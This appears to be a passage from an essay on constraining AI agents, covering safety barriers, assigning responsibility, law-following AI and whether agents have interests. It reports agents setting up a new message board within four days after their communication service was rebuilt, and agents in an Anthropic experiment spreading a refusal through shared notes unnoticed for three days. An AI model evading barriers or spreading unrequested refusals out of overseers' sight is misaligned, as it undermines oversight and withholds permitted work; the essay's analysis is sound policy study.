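There is some evidence that these measures work. OpenAI found a hundredfold reduction in harmful behaviour when it tested the agents with the protections it uses for its products. That test combined several protections, so it can't show which mattered. Barriers can also shift the problem elsewhere. After OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents were using to communicate, the agents had a new message board within four days.

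Lemieux and Abouzeid would allow departures from instructions that stay within an agreed scope, if a responsible person can see them at the time and overrule them. In an experiment at Anthropic, one agent declined to invent new kinds of misbehaviour, and others that shared its notes then declined too. Anthropic's staff noticed only three days later. An open refusal could have helped by telling them that something about the experiment needed another look.

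They give the agent no responsibility for prevention, since it controls none of the conditions around it. In most cases they assign the main responsibility to the developer and smaller shares to testing partners, users and the platforms that agents reach. They separate this responsibility from legal liability, but it shows where a threat of punishment might be useful. For example, a legislature could penalize a company that runs dangerous tests without checking that the environment is closed.

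### Agents designed to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes imposing legal duties directly on AI agents. In high-stakes settings such as government, the law would require agents to obey a broad set of rules, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law for them. The paper calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

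They argue in part that threats against the people behind an agent can be too weak. Immunity rules often protect American officials and the state from lawsuits over unlawful acts. An official who wants something illegal done usually needs other people to do it, and some of them may refuse. Replacing those people with obedient software would remove that obstacle.

The idea has a precedent in the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this law developed on the assumption that human agents must obey the law themselves. That duty keeps an employer from profiting by having an employee do the harm. The safeguard would be missing if the employer used an AI agent with no legal duties.

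Earlier writers imagined programmers translating statutes into computer code. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) had GPT-4, an old model by 2026, translate four legal statements into code. Three of the results ran properly but expressed the wrong rule, and two of those imposed duties on the wrong people. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid the translation by relying on an agent's ability to read laws as lawyers do. An agent can also misread laws, but it can look up cases or ask a lawyer.

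Telling an agent to obey the law isn't enough. Okamoto and colleagues also tested an instruction to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked. It helped all twelve models to some degree, but only one fully recovered when a user said the request was urgent. A law-following agent would need training that keeps it compliant when users pressure it, and somebody would still have to check its work.

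Perfect obedience to human law might also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI systems do them at superhuman speed or on a huge scale. Many crimes also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. A legislature would have to write some rules specifically for AI agents.

A law-following agent limits its user much as a person who refuses to help would. A man whose agent won't falsify his tax return can still falsify it himself, so he loses only the agent's capable help. That loss will matter more as people hand more of their work to agents, and it matters most under a bad law. Human officials can delay carrying out an unjust order, but an agent that obeys every valid rule would carry it out promptly. Limiting the agent's duty to obey to core constitutional and criminal rules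 reduces this danger for private users. In government, where the danger is greater, constitutional rules at least protect citizens against some unjust orders.

### If AI systems have interests of their own

If Nerantzi and Sartor are right that AI agents have no moral rights, the main objections to threatening punishment and to preventing conduct outright do not apply to the agent. Lowering its score in training does not use anyone as a means, and no one suffers a punishment that comes too late. Closing off its options does not take away a choice it has an interest in making. But users still have interests, and a barrier that blocks a nurse's question about an overdose harms her patient whether or not the model has any interests.

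Nobody has shown that current AI systems can suffer or that anything matters to them, but the possibility is hard to rule out. If an agent could suffer, a painful penalty would need the same kind of defence as a prison sentence, including some limit on its severity.

It would also be hard to punish the right agent. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of the same model, and some declined to join. Retraining that model as punishment would also affect the copies that had refused. On Farrell's principle, that would be as unjust as punishing an offender's relatives. A developer could still retrain the model to make it safer, just as the state may quarantine a patient who has done nothing wrong. But the developer would have to keep the burden as light as possible.

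If AI systems have interests, threats against them could be more effective but also harder to justify. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving advanced AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that the systems would gain more from cooperating with people than from fighting them. A court could then take a system's property, but having more to protect could also make the system more dangerous to threaten.

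A designer who makes an agent law-abiding from the start overrides nobody, whereas Persson and Savulescu's God Machine overrides people who already have plans of their own. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended creating robots that want to serve on roughly these grounds. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object that a being with human-like moral standing should be able to value itself properly and question the values its makers gave it. Their objection is strong against an agent designed to sacrifice itself for a user's convenience, but weaker against one that merely won't commit murder, because the same is true of a well-brought-up person.

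While it is unclear whether an AI agent can be hurt, a developer has some reason to prefer external limits, such as a closed test environment, to penalties, if the two protect people equally well. Anthropic took a small precaution of this kind in 2025, when it let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. These users can start a new conversation at once, so little is lost if the model has no interests to protect.
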